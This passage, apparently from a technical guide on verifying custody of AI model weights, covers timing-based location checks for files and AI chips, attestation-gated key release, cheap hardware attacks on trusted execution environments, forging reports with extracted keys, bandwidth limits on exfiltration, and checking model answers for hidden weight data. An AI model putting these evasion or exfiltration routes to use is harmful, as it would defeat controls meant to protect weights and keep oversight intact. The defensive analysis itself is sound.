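Brass and Aarne give an example in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. A regulator wants to know whether a chip sold to a Japanese company is still in Japan, so it times a signal between the chip and a landmark server in Osaka. If the chip is in a Tokyo data centre, the signal takes 4.665 ms each way. At the speed of a signal in fibre, the chip is at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. If the chip is in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 ms each way. The chip could then be up to 4,848 km away, so the regulator can't rule out China and should investigate.

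If the calculation uses the speed of light in a vacuum, though, the limit for the Tokyo chip becomes 1,400 km. A circle of that size around Osaka includes part of north-eastern China, so an honest owner could not show that the chip is outside China. IAPS expects this to happen often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

Real networks are also much slower than light in fibre, because data rarely takes a direct route. In one of IAPS's examples, a packet from Moscow to New York passes through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and travels 11,050 km instead of 7,500 km. Some delays are too long to rule out any location on Earth. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 ms between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. In 356 ms a signal in fibre could go 35,600 km and back, and no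 two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart.

### Using several landmarks

The reply time to one landmark places the machine within a circle, and reply times to several landmarks place it where their circles overlap. Suppose two landmarks are 1,000 km apart, one due west of the other on a flat map, and each gets a reply in 6 ms. A signal in fibre can travel at most about 600 km each way in that time, so each circle has a radius of 600 km. The circles overlap in an area 200 km wide and about 660 km from north to south. A third landmark, 600 km north of the midpoint, gets a reply in 5 ms, so the machine is within 500 km of it. That leaves the northern end of the overlap, an area less than 200 km wide and about 230 km long.

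A machine's operator can easily make it look farther from a landmark than it is, but can't make it look closer. A machine in the room next to the landmark can wait 10 ms before replying and look as if it might be 1,000 km away. Timing therefore sets only a maximum distance. A developer can prove that a machine is outside China by showing that it is close to Osaka, but not by showing that it is slow to answer a landmark in Shanghai.

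Much geolocation software converts each reply delay into a best guess at the distance. A cheat can then shift the estimated position by delaying some replies more than others. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which such attacks moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km with a 74% chance of escaping detection. If the checker instead treats each delay only as a maximum distance, added delay enlarges the area where the machine could be, but the true position is still inside it.

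According to IAPS, timing usually locates a machine to within 10 to 1,000 km, and recent methods have a median error below 10 km if there are plenty of landmarks in the right places. But most of this research assumes that nobody is trying to cheat, so a dishonest machine could be farther from its estimated location than these figures suggest.

The landmarks must also be trustworthy. In one study that IAPS describes, an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 km.

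### Timing the blocks

So far the checker has located a machine, but not the file. The checker could also run the block test from the previous section on the same machine. But Peterson and colleagues explain that a checker who runs the two tests separately learns only that an intact copy exists somewhere and that the machine answering is in a certain area. The copy could still be far from the machine.

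One proposal is to time the block test. Each landmark asks for random blocks and measures how long each one takes to arrive. The storage company only has to look up each block and its tag, because combining the blocks into one short answer would add a calculation that takes an unpredictable amount of time.

In fibre, every millisecond spent on anything but travel adds 100 km to the radius. A solid-state drive finds a random block in about 0.1 ms, which adds 10 km. A hard disk needs roughly 10 ms, which adds 1,000 km. Copy 36, on tape in a vault near Dublin, can't be timed because someone would have to fetch the tape and load it. The checker can't safely subtract a typical disk delay from each measurement, because a holder with a faster disk could use the spare time to fetch the block from elsewhere.

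For copy 14, the customer could put a landmark in Frankfurt and ask for 460 random blocks, one after another, allowing 2 ms for each. The test takes about a second. The Merkle tree's 29 hashes for each block can follow later, since the holder can't change a block after sending it. If more than 1% of the file is more than 200 km of fibre from the landmark, the holder has less than a 1% chance of passing.

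Measured results for cloud storage are more modest than this arithmetic suggests. In *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?*, Benson, Dowsley and Shacham (2011) wanted to check that a provider keeps copies in several data centres. Their model accurately identified which site of Amazon's CloudFront delivery network was serving test machines across the continental United States. Choosing among known sites is easier than finding an unknown one, but it is often enough for a customer because the contract normally names the site.

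Gondree and Peterson developed the combined test further in 2013. Methods like theirs can produce tighter limits by measuring how fast data actually travels between landmarks. If ordinary traffic in a region covers only 100 km per millisecond, a 10 ms round trip suggests a limit of 500 km instead of 1,000. IAPS notes that this works only if the provider has no private network much faster than the public internet. Gondree and Peterson acknowledged that a provider might have one if it rented "dark fibre", which is unused cable that a company can lease for itself. The 1,000 km limit would still hold, because light travels no faster in a leased cable, but the 500 km limit would not. A checker who suspects cheating should therefore use the 1,000 km limit.

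In 2017, *Proofs of Data Residency* (Dang, Purwanto and Chang) still described accurate and reliable results as difficult to get because networks are so noisy. The paper split the problem into finding the server and checking that the file is on it, and concentrated on the second.

Timing can also show that there is more than one copy of a file, which the ordinary block test can't. If landmarks in Frankfurt and Oslo both get random blocks within 2 ms during the same second, there must be at least two copies, because the two circles don't overlap and nobody can move 2 TB between the cities that quickly. *GoAT* (Maram, Bentov and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to improve on proofs of replication, which can't show whether all the copies are on one hard drive. Its method proves that a file is inside a strict geographic boundary, so a storage company can prove that it keeps copies in several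 regions.

### The relay problem

In a relay, a machine in the right place answers with data kept somewhere else. Suppose the cloud company has a small server in Frankfurt but stores copy 14 in Dublin, about 1,100 km away. When the Frankfurt server receives a challenge, it requests the block from Dublin and passes it on. The relay passes separate tests of location and possession, because the server is in Frankfurt and the blocks are correct.

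Timing the blocks catches the relay if the time limit is short enough. The challenge specifies which block to return, so the server can't request it from Dublin in advance, and the round trip adds at least 11 ms in fibre. The company therefore fails with a limit of 2 ms but passes with a limit of 15 ms, which a checker might set to allow for hard disks. Any slack in the limit lets a relay fetch blocks from farther away.

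The checker can also ask for more data than a relay could fetch before the deadline. Answering a whole-file hash challenge takes about 17 minutes from a local copy, while a relay with a 10-gigabit connection would need 27 minutes just to fetch copy 14 from Dublin, so it would miss a 20-minute deadline. But a connection ten times faster, which is common between large data centres, could deliver the file in under three minutes. This test is therefore weak against a cloud company, though it may work against a small partner.

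Even a perfect timed test covers only the time when it runs. A company that knows about a test on Tuesday can copy the file to Frankfurt on Monday and delete it on Wednesday. The checker should repeat the test at unpredictable times. It should also keep each test short because, as Peterson and colleagues point out, a holder could fetch missing blocks while the test is running.

A visit removes most of these difficulties. An inspector can connect a laptop to the storage machine, unplug the building's outside connections and ask for the 460 blocks. If they still arrive, the file is inside. The cloud company may well refuse, since other customers would lose service. In that case, the inspector can ask it to move copy 14's machine to an isolated network first. An inspector learns very little from just looking at a rack of servers, because nobody can see which files are on them.

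### Location checks on AI chips

Governments have taken more interest in locating chips than files, mainly because the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and smugglers evade these controls. A chip is also convenient to locate because it is a single object and can contain a secret key that identifies it.

Satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 metres, but IAPS reports that researchers faked the signals with equipment costing around $200, and that a University of Texas team steered a yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything wrong. The signals also often can't get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

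Brass and Aarne therefore recommend timing a chip's replies. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with its key, and the landmark uses the delay to calculate how far away the chip could be. They think existing AI chips could probably do this after a software update, and that a few dozen landmarks would be enough to check that chips aren't in restricted countries. They estimate that this would cost under $1 million over several years. At their figures of at most $3,000 to set up a landmark and $6,500 a year to run it, 36 landmarks would cost up to about $810,000 over three years.

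The method is weakest near borders. Kaliningrad, in Russia, is about 100 km from Gdansk, in Poland, which adds only 1 ms to a round trip. To tell the two cities apart, a regulator would need a landmark in or very near Gdansk and an unusually direct connection to the chip. A register of where each chip should be would help, because a smuggler would then have to find chips registered close to where they wanted to use them.

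The result also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone extracts it, an ordinary computer in Tokyo can sign replies for a chip in Shanghai. Tee and Happel warn that a person with physical access to the chip may be able to extract the key (*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, 2026). They propose recognising each chip by its physical quirks instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. A fingerprint that takes a long time to measure can't be part of the timed reply.

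Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The software can help a cloud company back up a claim about where its chips are, but a smuggler would not install it.

The US Congress may soon make location checks compulsory for advanced AI chips. In March 2026, a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require the Department of Commerce to introduce the checks and make manufacturers report credible signs of smuggling (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The Senate bill did not specify a method, according to AI Frontiers. The Senate later included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*,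 2026). On 3 December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the final version (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

If the Act becomes law, it could give people who check custody useful new evidence, provided the government or the manufacturers share the results. It would mostly help with copies that are running, because neither a tape backup nor a thief who only wants to store the weights for later needs an AI chip.

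### Tying a machine to a known data centre

A cloud company already knows which machines are in its buildings. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses that knowledge in a scheme called Data Center Execution Assurance.

Hardware attestation shows what software is running in a trusted execution environment, but not whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or somebody's garage. The location matters for security because a person who can open the machine may be able to read its protected memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. Chip makers explicitly do not claim to protect against such attacks.

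The scheme combines evidence from two companies. The chip maker vouches for the processor, and the cloud company vouches for a second security chip in the same machine, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). In its stronger form, for a customer renting a whole machine, it works like this:

1. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM of each machine in its data centres.
2. When the machine starts, the TPM records hashes of the software that controls it.
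3. That software creates a signing key, which the TPM allows it to use only if the recorded hashes match the approved versions.
4. The protected environment puts the hash of the matching public key in its own hardware attestation.
5. The checker sends a new random number and gets back two signed reports, one from the processor and one made with the signing key. It checks both signatures and the cloud company's certificate, and confirms that the reports name the same key and describe the same software.

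Steps 3 to 5 are meant to stop a relay, in which an operator runs the model on a machine at home and forwards questions about the TPM to an unmodified machine in the cloud. Each report would be genuine, but they would come from different machines. If the home machine's attestation contains that machine's own key, it won't match the cloud machine's report. If the operator changes the cloud machine's software to answer on behalf of the home machine, the hashes change and the signing key stops working.

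Rezabek and colleagues tested the scheme on Google's cloud with Intel processors. Producing and comparing the reports took roughly 0.6 seconds. That is fast enough for a customer but far too slow for a timed reply, because a signal in fibre could travel 60,000 km and back in that time. A checker who also wants a timing result needs a separate, faster reply.

The certificate often includes the cloud region and the "availability zone", a smaller group of data centres within it. Rezabek and colleagues treat this as a privacy problem and suggest ways to hide the location. Someone checking custody would want to see the location, because it gives them a signed statement about one machine instead of only the cloud company's general promise about Frankfurt.

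The evidence is still the cloud company's own statement. The scheme assumes that the company certifies only machines in its own buildings, doesn't tamper with them, and clears a machine's keys if it leaves. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a large provider has too much to lose by cheating. That argument is reasonable for a customer worried about a small company that rents space in the cloud, but it doesn't help a regulator who suspects the cloud company itself. When a customer rents only part of a machine, the cloud company also controls the software that stands in for the TPM, so the evidence depends even more on the company's honesty.

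Few customers could use the stronger form when the paper appeared. Of the five cloud companies it compares, only Google offered everything needed. The prototype is also limited to the main processor. A trillion-parameter model would run mostly on AI chips, so a developer would need further evidence that those chips belong to the same machine.

### Chip, file and key

A model can be spread across three places without anyone making an extra copy. For example, the encrypted file might be in Frankfurt, the key in a hardware security module in Zurich, and the AI chips that run the model in Dublin. A checker could locate the file with a timed block test, the chips with a chip check, and the security module by timing its replies. However, many such modules reply so slowly that the circle of possible locations would be very large.

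Which result matters depends on the question. Someone worried that a country's authorities could seize the weights needs to know where both the file and the key are held. An export regulator may care most about where the chips are. None of the three tests shows who can send instructions remotely. Every machine could pass a test showing that it is in Europe while one of the developer's six key holders in Canada used the machines from Toronto.

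The wording of a result should reflect what the checker did. After the test on copy 14, the customer could say: "At 14:05 on 3 June, the holder returned 460 random blocks of the encrypted file, each within 2 ms of a request from our Frankfurt landmark. Over fibre, that puts the blocks within 200 km of the landmark." This is good evidence that a copy was in the area, but "the weights are in Germany" would overstate the result. A 200 km circle around Frankfurt also reaches into France.

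Passing a location test is not evidence that there was no copy elsewhere, and Peterson and colleagues say their method can't rule one out. They argue that a storage company has little reason to keep a second copy, because paying for both would cancel the saving from moving the data somewhere cheaper. That makes sense for a company cutting costs on a huge archive, but it is much less reassuring for model weights, which are small and valuable. Storing an extra 2 TB in the cloud costs perhaps $50 a month, so a developer could pass a test in Frankfurt every day for a year while keeping a second copy in Singapore.

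## Tying weights to approved hardware

A second copy of the weights in Singapore is less worrying if nobody there can read it. A developer can encrypt every copy it hands out and send the decryption key to a machine only after the machine's hardware attestation passes a check, a practice called key release. Which machines can get the key then matters more than where the files are.

In the worked example, copy 39 would benefit most. It is in a customer's server room in Oslo, and the customer has the key. Suppose the developer replaces it with a newly encrypted copy and keeps the new key itself. The customer can still run the model on its own machine, but only inside a trusted execution environment. (This does nothing about any readable copy the customer has already made.)

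### What a trusted execution environment does

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, notes that methods for computing on data without decrypting it were not yet practical for AI models. The machine running a model therefore has to decrypt the weights, and a trusted execution environment limits where it can do so.

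On an ordinary server, an administrator can read everything in memory. In a trusted execution environment, the processor encrypts data before sending it to the memory chips and keeps the key in its own circuits, where no software can read it. The administrator still decides which programs run but sees only encrypted data. The processor also turns off the debugging tools that would let someone pause a program and inspect its contents.

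Intel's SGX protects a single program in this way. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a software imitation of a complete computer), so developers can run their software with few changes.

Large models run mostly on separate AI chips. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a protected mode and sign their own hardware attestation. A developer can also attach a chip without this mode to a protected processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic call that approach "not airtight" because the weights travel to the chip unencrypted. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a 2 TB model must be spread across at least 25 of them. Their paper does not cover the connections between AI chips, so the developer would have to check whether someone could read the weights there.

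### One key release from start to finish

For copy 39, a key release could go like this:

| Step | What the developer now knows | Whom it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer encrypts the weights, puts the key in a key service (software that guards keys) and sends the encrypted file to Oslo. | Nobody can read this file without the key. | Its own staff and whoever runs the key service |
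| 2. The customer starts the machine, and the processor sets up the protected environment. | Nothing yet | Nobody yet |
| 3. The processor hashes the software as it loads. The result is called a measurement. | Nothing yet, because the measurement is still in Oslo | Nobody yet |
| 4. The key service sends a random number. The machine returns a signed report with that number, the measurement and a new public key. | Someone has answered this particular request. | Nobody yet, because the developer hasn't relied on the answer |
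| 5. The key service checks the signature, the chip maker's certificates, any revocations, the random number and the measurement. | A genuine chip is running approved software, provided its signing key is still secret. | The chip maker and whoever reviewed the software |
| 6. The key service encrypts the weights' key with the machine's new public key and sends it. | Only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. | The approved software, which must not pass the key on |
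| 7. The software decrypts and hashes the weights, then puts the hash in another signed report. | The machine has loaded the listed weights. | The approved software, which calculated the hash |

The random number in step 4 prevents the customer from reusing an old report. The new public key prevents a relay, in which the customer forwards the request to a properly protected machine elsewhere. That machine would produce a valid report, but the customer couldn't unlock the returned key because the private key would still be inside that machine.

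### Who guards the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the key service. The easiest is a cloud company's built-in service, which may already support hardware attestation. However, the cloud company could bypass the rules, and a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could easily edit them.

The developer can avoid this by running a key service on its own machines, but it must then build the service securely, including the software that checks the reports. It can also put the service inside the trusted execution environment, so the key never leaves that environment. The paper says RAND's Security Levels 4 and 5 effectively require this. This is difficult with some current systems because they have nowhere to store a key while they are switched off.

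Anyone who can edit the release rules can in practice decrypt the weights. The "key holder" column in the register should therefore name these people, even if they never see the key.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* divides the work further, among three services. The key service passes the machine's report to a checking service, which compares it with a list of approved measurements from a third service. The checking service can also send reports from NVIDIA or Intel chips to the company that made them for checking. If everything matches, the machine gets a token that it can exchange for the key. Different organisations could run these services, but each service would then need protection. For example, someone who could add a measurement to the approved list could get the key sent to software of their choice.

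NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the responsibilities as follows:

| Party | Responsible for | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Choosing the approved software and the release rules | Access to the customer's systems and stored data |
| Data owner | Deciding what data goes in and what logs to keep | Readable weights or their key |
| Platform operator | Running and maintaining the machine | Readable weights or their key |
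| Key-release authority | Applying the rules and recording each release | Control of the machine, by default |

In Oslo, the customer is both data owner and platform operator. If the developer also runs the key service, only two parties fill all four roles, and the developer keeps the only record of key releases. That record is useful evidence of custody because it shows which machines received the key and when, but a regulator would have more reason to believe it if an independent organisation ran the key service.

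NVIDIA's design does not protect against flaws in the approved software, a dishonest key-release administrator or physical attacks. The customer can also switch off the machine at any time.

### What a measurement covers

The processor combines the hashes of successive pieces of software into one measurement. Suppose three pieces have hashes of 40, 31 and 73 under the toy method used earlier, in which the hash of a number is its remainder after division by 97:

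- 40 followed by 31 is 4031, which gives 54
- 54 followed by 73 is 5473, which gives 41.

The measurement is 41. If someone changed the second piece so that its hash was 32, the measurement would be 44. Loading the original pieces in the order 40, 73, 31 would give 28.

The developer needs to know which measurement to expect. The best way to find out is a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical program. The developer and the customer can each build the program and compare the results. The developer can read the code to check that it doesn't export the weights, and the customer can check that it doesn't leak prompts. If only one of them builds the program, the other has to trust that nothing was added.

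The measurement must also cover every setting that affects what the program does. For example, an approved program might have a start-up option that saves a copy of everything it loads. If the measurement doesn't cover that option, the customer can turn it on without changing the measurement. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system.

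If researchers find a flaw in an approved program, the developer has to issue a new version and remove the old version's measurement from the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that otherwise an attacker can start the old version, get the key and use the flaw to take the weights.

### Checking which weights the machine loaded

A measurement taken at launch covers the weights only if the developer arranges it, as Tinfoil does with the top hash of a Merkle tree. In step 7 of *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) instead has the program that runs the model hash the weights and report the result. The program is open source, so an outsider can check that it does this correctly, then compare the reported hash with the developer's manifest without seeing the weights. One approved program can therefore load many different models and report which one it has loaded, whereas Tinfoil's method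 fixes the model before the machine starts.

Imamura's paper is mainly about running audits inside protected machines, and its working prototype checks short Python programs, not model weights. The paper also notes that a hash only identifies a file, so if the developer gives a regulator the hash of a hollow model, the machine will correctly report that it has loaded that model.

The program also has to hash the weights in the form the machine will run. If it hashes the weights and then compresses them, the report will identify the full-precision model while the machine runs the compressed one. Gloria Z warns that two different models can share a hash if the program leaves out how the numbers are arranged, perhaps to keep a model's design secret. For example, the numbers 1 to 6 could form two rows of three or three rows of two. A model would use these two tables differently, but a hash of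 the six numbers alone would be the same.

Sharif proposes a signed record that connects the weights' hash and the hardware attestation to the key that signs the model's answers. A customer who sees only the answers could then check that they came from the reported deployment.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI models in trusted execution environments, published the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard format for key-release rules. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, said the manifest "protects the model from the customer" (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*).

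This manifest identifies the weights, as an ordinary manifest does, and also lists the approved measurements and the evidence a machine must supply. The developer and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it. The key service must be configured in advance with the manifest it will accept, because otherwise a customer could write and sign a more permissive one.

Permission to use the key expires unless the machine renews it. If the customer in Oslo stopped paying, the developer could refuse the next renewal, and the machine would have to stop serving the model and wipe its key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique acknowledges that a status change in the software doesn't by itself prove that the key is gone from memory, and warns that if approved software includes a function for exporting the weights, hardware attestation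 won't remove it.

OPAQUE supplies 91 automated checks that anyone can run. Siddique also ran a demonstration in which the key service released a key to approved software and refused it to a modified version. Both use invented hardware reports. The demonstration runs on an ordinary computer with a placeholder key, and the checks don't cover the cryptography in reports from AI chips. Passing the checks shows that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that a real chip will protect the weights.

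According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence, but an outsider can't repeat it using the public checks. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software matched across 5,948 files, which helps someone check the software but not the chips. Before relying on the system for copy 39, the developer should test it on the machine in Oslo, first with the approved software and then with a modified version that the key service should reject.

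### Attacks on the hardware

Someone who can open the machine may be able to bypass these protections by putting a device between the processor and the memory, which are separate components. Researchers have published several cheap attacks on the connection between them. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory.

| Attack | Equipment and access | What it broke |
|---|---|---|
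| BadRAM, 2024 | $10 of equipment | AMD's protection |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | A device costing under €50 and limited access to the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| WireTap, 2025 | A device costing up to $1,000, fitted to the memory | Intel SGX with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | A device costing under $1,000, fitted to the memory | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

The details of BadRAM come from SecurityWeek, and those of Battering RAM come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the attack's discoverers work. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) compares Battering RAM with WireTap.

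TEE.fail is the most serious attack for custody. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers extracted signing keys from some fully updated machines that still had trusted status. They also used those keys to defeat NVIDIA's protection, which could let an attacker run AI software without a trusted execution environment.

Intel replied to *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remained outside what its technology is meant to stop. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix. A buyer could easily have expected protection against physical attacks. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats another company's claim that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". RAND's 2024 report was more careful. It requires protection against physical attacks for Security Levels 4 and 5, which the chips in the table don't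 provide on their own.

Some attacks need no physical access. A timeline from the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering, and HyperTheft, which in 2024 used patterns in encrypted data to extract model weights. Chip makers can block some software attacks with an update, though this may make the chips slower.

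### What a thief can do with a signing key

A chip signs its measurements with a key stored inside it, but someone who extracts that key can write and sign a false report.

Suppose the customer in Oslo extracts the signing key from its own server. The customer then uses an ordinary computer to request the weights' key and receives a fresh random number. It writes a report containing that number, the approved measurement and a public key of its own, and signs it with the extracted key. The certificates are genuine, and the chip maker has no reason to revoke them. The key service therefore sends the weights' key, and the customer saves an unencrypted 2 TB file. The customer can also forge the report in step 7, because it knows which hash the developer expects. Pogorelec notes that a verifier can't tell from a valid signature whether the key was authorised or stolen.

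The customer could also use a signing key from a different machine, such as a second-hand server, if the developer accepts any genuine chip of the right type. The developer can prevent this by accepting only the certificates of machines it has registered, but the customer could still attack the registered machine.

The danger therefore depends on who owns the machine. Copy 14 is in a cloud company's data centre in Frankfurt, where most administrators have no need to touch the server. A thief would have to get past the guards and fit a device without colleagues noticing. In Oslo, the customer has the keys to the server room and can take as long as it wants to fit one. A regulator checking a developer's own machines has the same problem, because the developer has both a reason to cheat and physical access to the chips.

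Gloria Z considers the hardest case, an international treaty on AI. A government might have access to the chips before inspectors arrive and influence over the companies that make them. Anyone who controls a chip maker's certificates can approve a new signing key and produce valid reports without any chip. Gloria Z therefore argues that relying only on chip makers from one country would probably be unacceptable.

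### How supporters answer

Supporters of hardware attestation accept much of this. Another article from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, acknowledges that the technique assumes an attacker who does not physically possess the machine. It argues that the technique still reduces the number of parties one has to trust, though not to zero. The argument is good for Frankfurt, where the developer would otherwise have to trust every administrator who could read the server's memory, but weaker for Oslo, because the customer is the party the developer most wants to exclude.

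One remedy is to keep the machine off the customer's premises. Imamura recommends running his proposed audits on machines hosted by a party with no reason to cheat, such as a cloud company with tightly controlled buildings. The customer in Oslo could rent a machine in a Norwegian data centre, and the location schemes described earlier could help show that it was there. If the machine had to stay on the customer's premises, the developer could ask for a locked cage, cameras and surprise inspections, although the customer would still control the building.

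Chip makers can also revoke the certificates for compromised keys or faulty versions of their chips' internal software. Later reports that depend on those certificates fail the check, and the machine needs an update before it can get the key to the weights again. But someone has to discover the problem first, and revocation does not affect any copy of the weights the customer has already made.

The most ambitious proposals combine several kinds of evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds isolated networks, physical monitoring, memory wiping and repeated calculations on different kinds of trusted hardware. Repeating a calculation on another company's chip makes it harder to lie about what a machine did, but it doesn't help keep the weights secret, because each extra machine that decrypts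 them can also be attacked.

Limiting the network connection is more useful against theft. At a neutral data centre, leaking the 2 TB file over a 1 megabit per second connection would take about 185 days. The same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens per second, which is plenty for one customer's answers. The limit would not stop someone who could walk in and copy the weights to a drive, so the building would still need guards.

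## Showing that no other copy exists and that deleted copies are gone

Guards and slow connections make it harder to copy the weights, but a regulator may ask the developer to show that nobody has done so. The evidence has to come from the places where a copy could be, the routes it could have left by, and the people who could have made it, because no test of the file can show that it hasn't been copied.

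### Why two copies look like one

Suppose Alice has one copy of the weights and Bob has two. Bob keeps his second copy on an unplugged drive and runs exactly the same software as Alice. A checker can ask each of them for random blocks, a fresh hash of the whole file or a timed reply, and can repeat the test a million times. The answers depend only on the challenge and the copy that is plugged in, so Bob can answer everything that Alice can, just as quickly. A test of this kind therefore can't fail Bob for having a second copy without also failing Alice.

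Passing the tests therefore shouldn't change the checker's opinion about hidden copies. Suppose the checker starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of one. If both kinds of holder always pass, the chance afterwards is:

(0.2 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.2

Even proofs of replication and timed tests in two cities establish only a minimum number of copies. A checker would have to search the building to find the second copy in Bob's drawer, because testing the file can't reveal it.

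### The quantum exception

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares encryption to locking a document in a safe. If someone returns the safe and never had the key while holding it, they can no longer read the document. Returning an encrypted file doesn't give the same assurance, because the person may have kept a copy that they could decrypt if they got the key later.

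The solution relies on quantum states, which generally can't be copied. The sender uses one of two methods, A or B, to store each bit in a qubit, the quantum equivalent of a bit. Measuring the qubit in the way that matches the method reveals the bit, but measuring it the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit.

1. The sender uses the A bits to hide the message and keeps a record of the B bits as a check. The recipient doesn't know which qubits are which.
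2. To delete the message, the recipient measures every qubit the B way and sends back the results.
3. The sender compares the results with its record. If the B bits match, the recipient has almost certainly destroyed the A bits, and can't read the message even with the key.

A recipient who measured every qubit the A way would have to guess the B bits. With 20 B bits, the chance of guessing them all correctly is about one in a million.

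Quantum encryption with certified deletion doesn't help with a customer who has already run the model, because the recipient has to delete the encrypted message before getting the key. Someone with both could read the message and still produce a valid proof of deletion. The weights on an AI chip are also ordinary data, not quantum states. The method might suit an agent who stores an encrypted key in case the developer goes bankrupt, but the agent would have to keep the qubits intact throughout. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the method to public-key encryption and ordinary communication channels, but it still depends on quantum states.

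### Limiting how much data can leave

A developer that can't show that no other copy exists may still be able to show that a copy could not have left by a particular route. The main example is a slow network connection, because weights are much larger than the answers a model writes.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the systems where the weights are. Security software can block traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough over time that even a thief deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out unnoticed. It also said the work had forced it to understand how data was leaving its systems, which is useful for anyone compiling a register. Anthropic did not publish the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

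The calculation for the worked example is simple. The weights fill 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits, and a connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) carries 100 million bits each second:

16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

| Connection | Full weights, 2 TB | 4-bit version, 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days |

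The developer should base its limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be useful to a thief. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that this version can be much smaller than the versions companies normally run.

To use the limit as evidence, the developer has to calculate how much data could have left in total. Its main copy dates from 3 February and its custody statement from 1 June, 118 days later. At 1 Mbit/s, up to 1.27 TB could have left in that time. That rules out the theft of a full 2 TB copy over the connection, but not the theft of a 4-bit copy. To rule out both, the developer would have needed a limit below about 0.39 Mbit/s throughout.

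The total must include every connection. If each of the 40 copies had its own 1 Mbit/s connection, a thief who controlled all 40 sites could take a different part of the weights from each and have the full set in under five days. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, warn that a theft spread across thousands of servers could be over before anyone could respond.

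How low the limit can go depends on what customers receive. Brown and colleagues estimate that someone who uses a model only for text receives about 240,000 bits a day. They estimate 9.2 billion bits, nearly 40,000 times as much, for someone who also receives images, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video. A company can keep the limit low by producing the video on separate machines that don't have the main model's weights.

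In the Level 5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. They also suggest processing answers before they leave, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning. They acknowledge that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. A small model that produces a lot of video would need other protection.

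### Checking the answers for hidden data

A thief who controls the machine running the model could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg and colleagues propose detecting this by having a separate, trusted server repeat the model's token selection. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software uses a random number to choose one. With the same weights, prompt and random number, the server should nearly always choose the same token. Hiding data in an answer means changing some of its tokens, and the server can flag tokens that the model was very unlikely to produce.

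The match isn't perfect, and a careful thief can hide a little data in the small differences between runs on AI chips. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the method cut the share of traffic that could carry hidden data to less than 0.5%. For a 1 TB model, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that this would lengthen a theft from about one day to more than 200 days. By then the model might have lost much of its value.

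The checking server needs its own copy of the weights, so the developer has to add that copy to its register. The method covers only the model's answers, so it can't detect someone carrying a drive out of the building. A limit on the network can't detect that either. The developer's own deliveries to its 40 sites may have been exempt from the limit, so the developer needs a record of each delivery.

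### Complete records of access and keys

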